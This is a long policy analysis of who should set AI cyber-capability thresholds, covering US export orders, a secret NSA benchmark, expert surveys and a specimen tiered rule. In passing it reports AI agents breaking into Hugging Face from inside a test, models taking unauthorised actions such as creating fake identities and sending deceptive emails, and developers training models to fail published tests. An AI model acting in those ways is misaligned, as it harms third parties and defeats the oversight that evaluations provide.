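Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* asks what the export would be when someone uses a model remotely. It could be the weights, the computation or the capability. The weights stay on the developer's server, so treating them as the export doesn't work well. Treating capability as the export would match the security concern better, but the rule would then need a way to decide which answers transfer a dangerous ability. For example, it would have to distinguish between explaining to a foreign customer how to patch a server and writing an exploit for it.

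On 26 June, the department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the sudden loss of the models had weakened US allies' cyber capabilities. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the restrictions, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had meanwhile challenged the original order in court.

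Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead identify the technical features that concern it and publish them under 0Y521, a category for items that the government has not yet added to the permanent control list. This would be more predictable, because every developer would face the same threshold and could check its models in advance. But a threshold such as "can find zero-days" would repeat the mistake of 2013, because defenders need that ability as much as attackers do.

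### Function, purpose and user

The intrusion-software controls originally defined the tools they covered by what those tools do. Defenders' tools did many of the same things, so governments had to add exemptions based on purpose and user. A capability threshold for AI also defines models by what they can do. If models above the threshold needed an export licence for every foreign user, a US developer might have to delay giving one to a German browser maker that wanted to fix its own code.

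Exemptions can prevent that, but they require the supplier to know its customers. The developer of a closed model can vet customers, but a developer that publishes a model's weights doesn't know who will download them.

The strongest case for controlling closed models is that a hostile government might use them against banks or power grids before defenders are ready. Lawfare takes this concern seriously but argues that denying access won't keep the US ahead, because Chinese open-weight models are already at or near the frontier. That argument is stronger now that anyone can download a model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro. A US licence can still delay access to the newest closed models, and even a few months may help defenders prepare. But allied hospitals and software makers would lose that time to prepare if the licence also kept the models from them.

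## Who should set the threshold, and should it be public?

Ten days before the Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which hacking ability itself triggers a government review. National security officials set the threshold, and both the threshold and the test are secret. Critics object to the choice of officials and to the secrecy.

### Executive Order 14409

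Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and helps defend military networks, 60 days to do two things.

The first was to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The second was to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. A draft that Trump abandoned in May had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government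 access to frontier models*.

The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The wording leaves open whether the director sets the threshold, decides which models exceed it, or does both. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and O'Brien take it to mean that the director decides which models are covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both, and objects that nobody outside the process could then catch the director's errors.

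A working threshold has five parts. The order makes only two of them public, who decides and what happens when a model crosses the threshold. It describes a third, what is measured, in three words. Outsiders don't know the level, or whether the NSA tests a model alone or with a good harness.

Section 3(c) bars reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. That limit applies only to section 3, so it didn't stop the Commerce Department from using export powers against Anthropic. Later in June, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A developer aware of both events could reasonably doubt that it was free to refuse a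 "voluntary" review.

Two other parts of the order don't depend on the threshold. Section 4 directs prosecutors to prioritise hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud cases against people who use AI to break into computers, however capable the AI is. Section 2 creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and prioritise fixes. The White House launched the clearinghouse in July as GOLD EAGLE.

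The clearinghouse could reduce duplicate reports to open-source maintainers, who have thousands of flaws to fix. But according to *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a court filing by the non-profit Protect Democracy, it relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about threats. Those protections were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended them, and an official said at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without them.

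### The August framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went over the framework with a group of companies. The group also included Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

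The companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). But Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements. The companies may have accepted the plan without signing anything.

The framework is unclassified, but the government has not published it, so most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources. It reportedly covers models that are closed, state of the art and a risk to national security. One of Nolan's sources said the briefing did not clearly define "state of the art" or "national-security risk". Companies are expected to submit models that are nearly ready to launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's own employees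 reportedly have only limited use of it. Limiting employees' use would be valuable, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI before any release.

The framework leaves out open-weight models. This is hard to justify on security grounds, since a review before release matters most when nobody can recall the model afterwards. A voluntary American programme could not have made Moonshot AI submit Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it could have invited American developers of open-weight models to take part. Some of those developers fear losing customers to closed models that appear to have government approval. The small firm built its penetration-testing agent on an open-weight model, so neither the firm nor the model's developer takes part in the process.

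It is unclear how much the government has used the framework. On 27 August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to "all the models" but did not name any participants. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that his remarks did not establish that the pre-release programme was fully operational. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

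Protect Democracy sued four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. It wants the framework's text, the participants' names, the terms they accepted and the criteria for access. It isn't asking for the classified benchmark or threshold, so the threshold would stay secret even if the group won on every point.

### Secret tests and secret thresholds

The best reason to keep the test secret is that developers can train their models for a public one. A developer that wanted to avoid a review could train its model to fail the published tasks while keeping most of its hacking ability.

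A realistic test could also reveal unpatched flaws or methods the NSA uses against foreign networks. If this material got out, attackers could use it, as they used leaked NSA exploits in the WannaCry and NotPetya worms.

These are good reasons to hide the tasks, but much weaker reasons to hide the threshold. Announcing a threshold of, say, success in half of all attempts against a hardened network would not reveal any technique. A developer might stop just below a public threshold, but regulators usually want companies to know a limit and stay within it.

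Secrecy also affects developers unequally. Suppose a large developer submits three models that score 30%, 45% and 60% on its own cyber range, and learns that only the third is covered. It can infer that the threshold probably lies between the second and third models. A start-up with its first model has no earlier results to infer from, so it can't plan its launch around a possible 30-day review. The order also lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the companies with the strongest motive to game the test may learn the most about it.

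Outsiders can't find mistakes in classified tests. AISI disclosed the configuration error in its Zero Energy test, so readers could take it into account. If the NSA made a similar error, only people with security clearance could notice it.

| What could be published | Current position | Main danger of publishing | Main cost of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Classified | Developers train for them, and attackers learn methods | Few people can find errors |
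| Threshold level | Classified | Developers stop just below it | Developers can't plan |
| Each model's result | Shared with developers "as appropriate" | Thieves learn which models are worth stealing | Nobody can compare it with the developer's own rating |
| Framework | Unclassified but unpublished | Little | Companies outside the briefings can't judge whether to join |
| Criteria for trusted partners | Unpublished | Applicants tailor their answers | Rejected applicants can't challenge the decision |

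The case for secrecy is strongest for the tasks in the first row. A government could keep those secret and publish everything else, apart from some individual results. This would resemble a driving test, where learners know the standard but not the route. It would require a steady and expensive supply of new tasks. NIST already has a civilian platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026).

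### The NSA's two interests

The NSA is a natural choice to set a cyber threshold. It knows how capable states attack networks and can compare a model with tools that no university or company has seen. A civilian regulator would have to get much of this knowledge from others.

But the agency also wants to use the models. A June national security directive required intelligence and defence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the NSA is using a version of Mythos experimentally, to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The agency has a reason to set the threshold low, because when the director decides that a model is covered, the government can get up to 30 days with it before hospitals or software makers do.

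During those 30 days, the NSA might find a flaw in a popular browser. It could tell the browser's maker, or keep the flaw for use against a foreign government and leave the browser's users exposed. The order calls for restrictions on how the government uses a model, but doesn't specify what the government must do with the flaws it finds. The framework might, and publishing it would show whether it does.

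The government may also lack the capacity to evaluate models. According to the Brennan Center, the Trump administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and purged the NSA's leadership. Theo Bearman, an expert quoted by Rosen and O'Brien, doubts that government evaluators alone can keep up with new models and would also give qualified outsiders access. Bearman adds that outside evaluators have sometimes had too little time to reach firm conclusions. A short review is more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to report one the model doesn't have.

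### Independent assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping the classified test but having federally funded research centres check it. The Department of Defense would appoint centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute as assessors. They already have secure facilities and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

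This would be a clear improvement and would take only a modest amount of extra time. The assessors could catch a badly configured test without revealing any tasks. They would be less independent of the government, though, because the department whose work they checked also funds them and includes the NSA. They might readily report a technical mistake but hesitate to say that the threshold served the agency's interests.

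The Federation's second proposal concerns the trusted partners. The government has not publicly named the organisations that got Mythos 5 back first in June, or explained how it chose them. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get help with access, but gives no test for who qualifies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether any foreign government could be a partner.

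The Federation wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for early access based on what an organisation does. The criteria might cover anyone who maintains software that millions of people use, so volunteers who maintain open-source code could qualify without contacts in Washington. A small penetration-testing firm could check the criteria to see whether to apply. Early access gives a company an advantage over its competitors, and published criteria would also make it easier to detect favouritism in who gets it.

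### Developers, civilian regulators and kill switches

Developers currently set most cyber thresholds, including those that signatories to the EU Code must adopt. Developers know their models best and can respond within days, as OpenAI did when it paused some work on GPT-6 Astra. But they also decide how to interpret their own wording, as OpenAI did in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

A civilian regulator is the main alternative in Congress. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department authority over frontier AI and license private bodies to check developers' safeguards. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor, says oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". But the openness of any department, civilian or not, depends on its duties to publish and give reasons. The Commerce Department itself sent Anthropic the June order, with 90 minutes to comply.

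The UK separates testing from rule-making. AISI evaluates frontier models before deployment, and Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* compared an early version of the US plan to this approach. An evaluator can draw on intelligence expertise and still publish results. AISI publishes many of its results, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, helped review its hardest cyber range.

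AISI has also published failures in its own testing, in which models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake GitHub identities and sending deceptive emails. But AISI has not set a legal threshold, so its results inform other people's decisions about how much capability is too much.

Two bills in Congress concern the power to stop a model. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security slow or halt frontier models. Senator John Kennedy's bill would require developers to install an emergency kill switch but leave control of it in private hands. The Senate blocked Kennedy's bill in September. A kill switch would be useful if agents escaped from a test again, but whoever controls it would still need to know when to use it. It also couldn't stop copies of an open-weight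 model that people run on their own machines.

Fidler and Kristoffersen (2026), in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, welcome Congress's interest in the problem but warn that "cybersecurity" can become "a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices". The executive order shows how this might happen. The level of the threshold affects how long a browser maker must wait for a model that could find flaws in its software, how much risk hospitals bear in the meantime, and whether a small developer can compete with a large one. Skill at breaking into networks doesn't qualify anyone to make those trade-offs, but once officials call the threshold a cybersecurity matter, it can seem obvious that the NSA should set it and keep it secret. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* similarly describes decisions about access to AI models moving quietly out of open politics.

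### What 166 experts thought

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts from government, business, universities and civil society in autumn 2024 how much they agreed with 98 statements. The researchers, from Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI, scored each answer from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

| Who should set thresholds? | Mean score |
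|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, and governments later | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Of all 98 statements, respondents gave the lowest score to leaving thresholds to AI companies alone. They gave the highest score to the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), followed by the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). Respondents preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to state bodies (0.89) for checking whether a system had crossed a threshold. They also agreed, less strongly, that companies should tell the public when this happens (0.81).

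These answers count against the executive order's approach, in which one agency sets a threshold that the public can't check. The Federation's assessors would partly meet the demand for outside verification. But the experts also agreed, at 1.20, that a good measure tends to stop being good when it becomes a target, which is a reason to keep test tasks secret.

The survey is only modest evidence on this question. It concerned advanced AI in general, and its main findings don't address classified thresholds. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part and 116 finished. The statement that companies should notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold scored 1.33 among respondents outside the private sector and 0.5 among those within it.

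A broad panel would be slow, which matters when models improve quickly. Some respondents also worried that members of the public lack the technical knowledge to contribute. A panel could avoid much of both problems by deciding only how much harm is acceptable and leaving a technical body to update the test. The public would then have a say in the question that most needs public input, and the panel wouldn't have to meet every time a model solved a cyber range.

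### A limit shared between countries

The experts also wanted countries to harmonise their thresholds (mean score 1.14). Attackers can use a model from anywhere, so a strict limit in one country does little if another country allows the same model to circulate freely. A classified American threshold makes harmonisation harder because allies can't match a level they haven't seen.

At least one group has proposed a common limit. In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists suggested that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. Governments could negotiate over this capability limit, though it would need a definition of "serious".

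Governments have not yet agreed on a common cyber threshold. In 2023, 28 of them signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognises an urgent need to manage the risks of advanced AI collectively. Two years later, Schuett and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate. The Paris Call of November 2026 sets no common limits, so each country can still choose its own cyber threshold or have none.

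## What would a cyber threshold look like as a written rule?

Developers need to be able to apply a written cyber threshold before a launch, and regulators need to be able to enforce it afterwards. No government has published such a rule. Researchers have come closer, with recommendations from Berkeley, a template from the evaluator METR, and a proposal for minimum thresholds shared by all developers.

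### Three proposals

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) mainly proposes that regulators decide how much harm is acceptable and that developers show their models stay within that limit. Duties would start at a "substantial" increase in risk, which leaves a margin before a "severe" one. The margin would be wider for open-weight models, with duties starting, for example, when a model is halfway to the level of a human expert.

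Their cyber threshold is less precise than these principles. A model crosses it partly by having "sufficient expertise and ingenuity" to assist in novel or highly sophisticated attacks. Raman and colleagues also say that evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold, but that wording would make agreement difficult.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is much more specific. It defines two cyber tiers by how long a median human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

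| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task length | 8 hours | 40 hours |
| Before development | Protect the weights from most malicious attackers | Protect them from sophisticated state attackers, and tell government cyber agencies what to expect |
| Before internal use | – | Secure sandboxes, full logging and vetted teams |
| Before release | Identity checks for advanced offensive functions, monitoring and refusals | Background checks, real-time monitoring, usage limits and a presumption against open weights |

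METR wrote the draft to show developers how they might comply with the EU Code and SB 53. METR says the draft is not its own recommendation and may not reduce risks to an acceptable level. The draft's tiers specify a success rate but no test budget.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) do fix the budget in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. A model reaches their lowest threshold if it finishes The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, with 100 million tokens per attempt, a fixed harness and a number of attempts declared beforehand. They consider this threshold easier to defend than a figure such as 5% because no model released before 2026 had reached it. Higher thresholds would cover finding vulnerabilities and breaking into hardened targets.

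To avoid relying on one lucky run, the rule requires the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero. But with the method it specifies, a single success puts the lower end above zero however many attempts fail, so one success is enough to meet the requirement.

### A specimen rule

The rule below is an illustration. It combines parts of these proposals, and its numbers are placeholders.

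| Part | Specimen text |
|---|---|
| Scope | Models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and smaller ones that match a named reference model on a public screening test. Security agents for sale or download, if the model inside is in scope. People who use an agent only on their own systems are exempt. |
| Tier 1 trigger | Takes over a small, weakly defended test network in at least 10% of attempts |
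| Tier 2 trigger | Takes over a hardened test network in at least 10% of attempts |
| Test conditions | 29 attempts, each with up to $1,000 and seven days; safeguards off; best available harness; access to one ordinary machine inside the network; no human help |
| Doubtful results | The tier applies unless the developer shows with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 10% |
| Tier 1 duties | Notify the regulator, protect the weights, verify users of offensive functions and log their work |
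| Tier 2 duties | Also submit a safety case, allow outside tests, isolate the model during internal use and restrict offensive functions to vetted users. Publish the weights only if the regulator accepts the safety case. |
| Review | Every six months, with the old levels in force until the regulator replaces them |

The scope test starts with compute because developers can calculate it early. The screening test is meant to catch small models that are unusually good at hacking. Using compute alone, the main alternative, would spare small developers the screening test but miss those models. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* has a filter similar to the screening test, which lets a developer rely on cheap tests while its models score well below named models from early 2024.

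Both triggers require a model to take over a whole network because this shows it can link the steps of an attack. Task length, which METR's tiers use, would be easier to compare across models, but long tasks are scarce. The Decoder reports that METR could not give precise estimates above 16 hours when it tested Claude Mythos Preview on general tasks. A trigger based on uplift would better reflect fears about novices, but each test would need many volunteers. Without an uplift trigger, the specimen rule misses a model that teaches attackers well but can't finish an attack alone.

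The rule includes a budget because results depend heavily on it. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A budget in tokens would make models easier to compare over time, but a budget in dollars is closer to an attacker's real limit. A dollar budget also needs a time limit, since $1,000 would buy about 84 billion tokens from DeepSeek V4-Pro at the price AISI paid.

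At a 10% success rate, an attacker spending $1,000 per attempt would pay an average of $10,000 for each success. That is cheap enough to justify a duty, although a regulator could reasonably choose a different threshold.

The rule on doubtful results puts the burden of proof on the developer. A model must fail all 29 attempts to stay below a tier, so testers can stop at the first success. OpenAI followed the same principle when it applied stricter controls to Astra because it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities. If the regulator instead had to prove that the model's success rate is above 10%, it would need seven successes in 29 attempts, and a model with a true rate of 20% would stay below the tier about 64% of the time.

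The rule has two tiers of duties because acting on an early warning should take little effort. A single tier would be simpler, but legislators would have to choose between restricting many fairly harmless models and acting late on dangerous ones. The Tier 2 duties also apply to internal use because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test inside OpenAI.

### How a safety case carries the evidence

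The test results show how capable a model is, but not whether a particular release is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable in a given setting. Nuclear, aviation and railway companies already write them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents an early version of a safety case for cyber capabilities.

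The template starts with the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into testable claims. The developer lists the easiest ways the model could cause harm, such as helping a non-expert exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. It then chooses tasks to represent each one, explains why they are good substitutes for a real attack, and tests the model on them. The evidence might be that the model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice at finding vulnerabilities. The developer also lists "defeaters", or reasons the argument could be wrong, and monitors for new kinds of attack that would require it to revise the argument.

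The template argues that a model is safe because it is incapable, but a developer can't argue that about a model that can take over a hardened network. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, relies on safeguards instead. Testers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, and the developer uses that estimate to model how much the AI system would still help an attacker. A Tier 2 developer would need this kind of safety case.

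Later work has focused on whether such arguments deserve trust. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) lists reasons the cyber argument could fail ("defeaters"), including circular reasoning, key terms that change meaning, and attackers with undisclosed AI tools. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins (2026) argues that frontier developers should adopt more of the methods of established safety engineering.

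The most practical evidence comes from *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026). Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, partly because this would require the stealth of a top human. The reviewers pointed out that the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. They also found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", said whether the "AI model" included its tools and memory, or explained how long the argument would remain valid.

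A written rule can require all three, but someone still has to check the answers. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the DeepMind case, so a regulator that wanted to review a similar case in 30 days would need at least four people working full-time.

### A frontier model served online

With its cyber safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened network in all 12 attempts. A regulator's test would probably put it in Tier 2 after the first attempt, even though the public can use it only with safeguards. The safeguards affect whether OpenAI may release the model, and OpenAI would have to justify the release in a safety case.

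OpenAI already performs several of the Tier 2 duties, such as restricting advanced cyber functions to vetted users. The rule would therefore do more to help outsiders check OpenAI's behaviour than to change it.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that unrestricted public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion of expected cyber damage a year. By their calculation, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of that level to keep the added damage below $1 billion. The estimate rests largely on the researchers' own assumptions and leaves out everything the model does for defenders. About 73% of the estimated damage comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, where they believe AI defences are most mature. The 1.5% figure is unreliable as a target, but the calculation shows what an auditor should measure, such as how often false identities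 pass the checks and how often users get around refusals.

In this case the duty should fall on the model's maker, OpenAI, because only it can protect the weights, see every customer's logs and withdraw the model. Raman and colleagues similarly want developers, rather than the companies that build on their models, to estimate the risk of catastrophic events.

### The small firm's penetration-testing agent

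Suppose the small firm builds its agent on Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that the model alone falls in Tier 1. The firm's harness might lift the agent into Tier 2, so the model's own rating isn't enough to classify the agent. Testing the agent against the Tier 2 trigger could cost up to $29,000, plus access to a suitable network. A sensible amendment would let a builder skip the test by accepting the duties of the next tier.

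The firm can meet some of those duties, such as verifying its customers, logging the agent's commands and blocking attacks outside the agreed scope. But it can't write a convincing safety case for a model it didn't train, or protect weights that anyone can download. The rule would be too broad if it gave the firm all of a maker's duties. Builders should be responsible for what they add, namely the harness, any further training and the choice of customers.

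The rule also covers too little, because no duty on the small firm would stop an intruder from building a similar agent on the same model. The maker's decision to publish the weights matters most for public safety.

### A bank's in-house scanner

The third case is a bank that uses an AI model to search its own code for vulnerabilities. The specimen rule exempts the bank because it doesn't sell the model or use it to attack anyone. Without that exemption, the bank might have to pay to test a model that its maker had already tested, and would probably find fewer flaws in its code in the meantime.

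However, the exemption is too broad as written. A scanner that only reads code can do little damage outside the bank. But the bank might later let it test exploits and download software from the internet, as OpenAI's agents could before they broke into Hugging Face. The exemption should apply only if the agent has no route to systems the bank isn't authorised to test. A bank that needs such a route should have to log the agent's actions and have someone ready to stop the agent.

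These duties would fit into different laws. The EU Code could cover the maker because it already requires measurable tiers and lacks only common levels. SB 53 would need a larger change to do the same, since it enforces developers' own frameworks. The Cyber Resilience Act could cover the builder, though it now treats an agent only as a product to secure. DORA could cover the bank because it already sets conditions for attack tests. Hacking laws would still apply to intruders because those laws depend on permission and intent. Export controls would not reach published weights.

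### False alarms and misses

A false alarm puts duties on a model that is actually below the trigger, and a miss leaves a dangerous model without them. To avoid misses, the specimen rule produces many false alarms. It would miss a model with a true success rate of 10% about 5% of the time, but a model with a true rate of 2% would trigger the tier about 44% of the time.

Raman and colleagues recommend a larger test when the confidence interval overlaps the threshold. Suppose a developer whose model triggers the tier may run a new test of 46 attempts, and avoids the tier if the model succeeds at most once. The false-alarm rate for the 2% model would fall from 44% to about 10%, while the chance of missing the 10% model would rise from about 5% to 9%. Whether the retest is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

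If *p* is the probability that a model is over the trigger, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, imposing the duty is worthwhile when:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

This is the same as *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). The costs in these examples are invented.

| Duty | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Impose the duty if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the regulator and run more tests | $1 million | $1 billion | 0.1% |
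| Delay a model served online | $100 million | $1 billion | 9% |
| Delay publication of open weights | $100 million | $10 billion | 1% |

A light duty therefore justifies a very wide safety margin. A delay needs stronger evidence, because a false alarm would keep software makers from using the model to fix flaws. For open weights, the specimen rule could widen the margin by requiring a success rate below 5% before publication. Showing this would take 59 failures in a row.

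If OpenAI's suspicion about Astra had been wrong, the harm would have been a few weeks of slower work and later access for defenders. That seems acceptable, although a company with only one product might find a similar delay much harder to bear.

### When the level goes out of date

The main objection to any fixed level is that models will soon pass it. At the growth rate AISI estimated in February, models would go from METR's 8-hour tier to its 40-hour tier in about 11 months, and a legislature could hardly amend a statute that often.

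One reply is to tie the level to a reference model. METR's draft does this for one duty, dropping the requirement to protect a model's weights if a more capable model is free to download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little, but the same kind of comparison would be dangerous for release decisions. If each new model were allowed to be 20% more capable than the best one available, eight releases would raise the permitted capability more than fourfold. Raman and colleagues call this kind of comparison a "slippery slope", particularly for open-weight models.

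A fixed reference model avoids this problem. When a test becomes too easy, the regulator can run the reference model on both the old test and a harder one, then set the new trigger at an equivalent level so that the permitted capability stays the same. The regulator would need lasting access to the reference model, so it should choose one with open weights or require the developer to deposit a copy.

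The permitted capability may also need to change, and this is better done on a schedule. Under METR's draft, developers fully reassess their most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a replacement is imminent. At AISI's February rate, a trigger set at tasks of about 16 hours would leave time for one such review before models reached 40-hour tasks. The statute could contain only the duties and the burden of proof, so that the levels could change without a new law.

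The specimen rule keeps old levels in force if a review is late. An automatic expiry date would put more pressure on the regulator to finish on time, but developers could benefit from delaying the review. The regulator should hold an early review whenever an open-weight model reaches Tier 2, because vetting the users of online models would then protect the public less. If defences improved enough, the regulator could raise the level. Raman and colleagues think this adaptive approach may suit cyber risks better than biological ones, because software patches are usually quicker and cheaper than physical defences.
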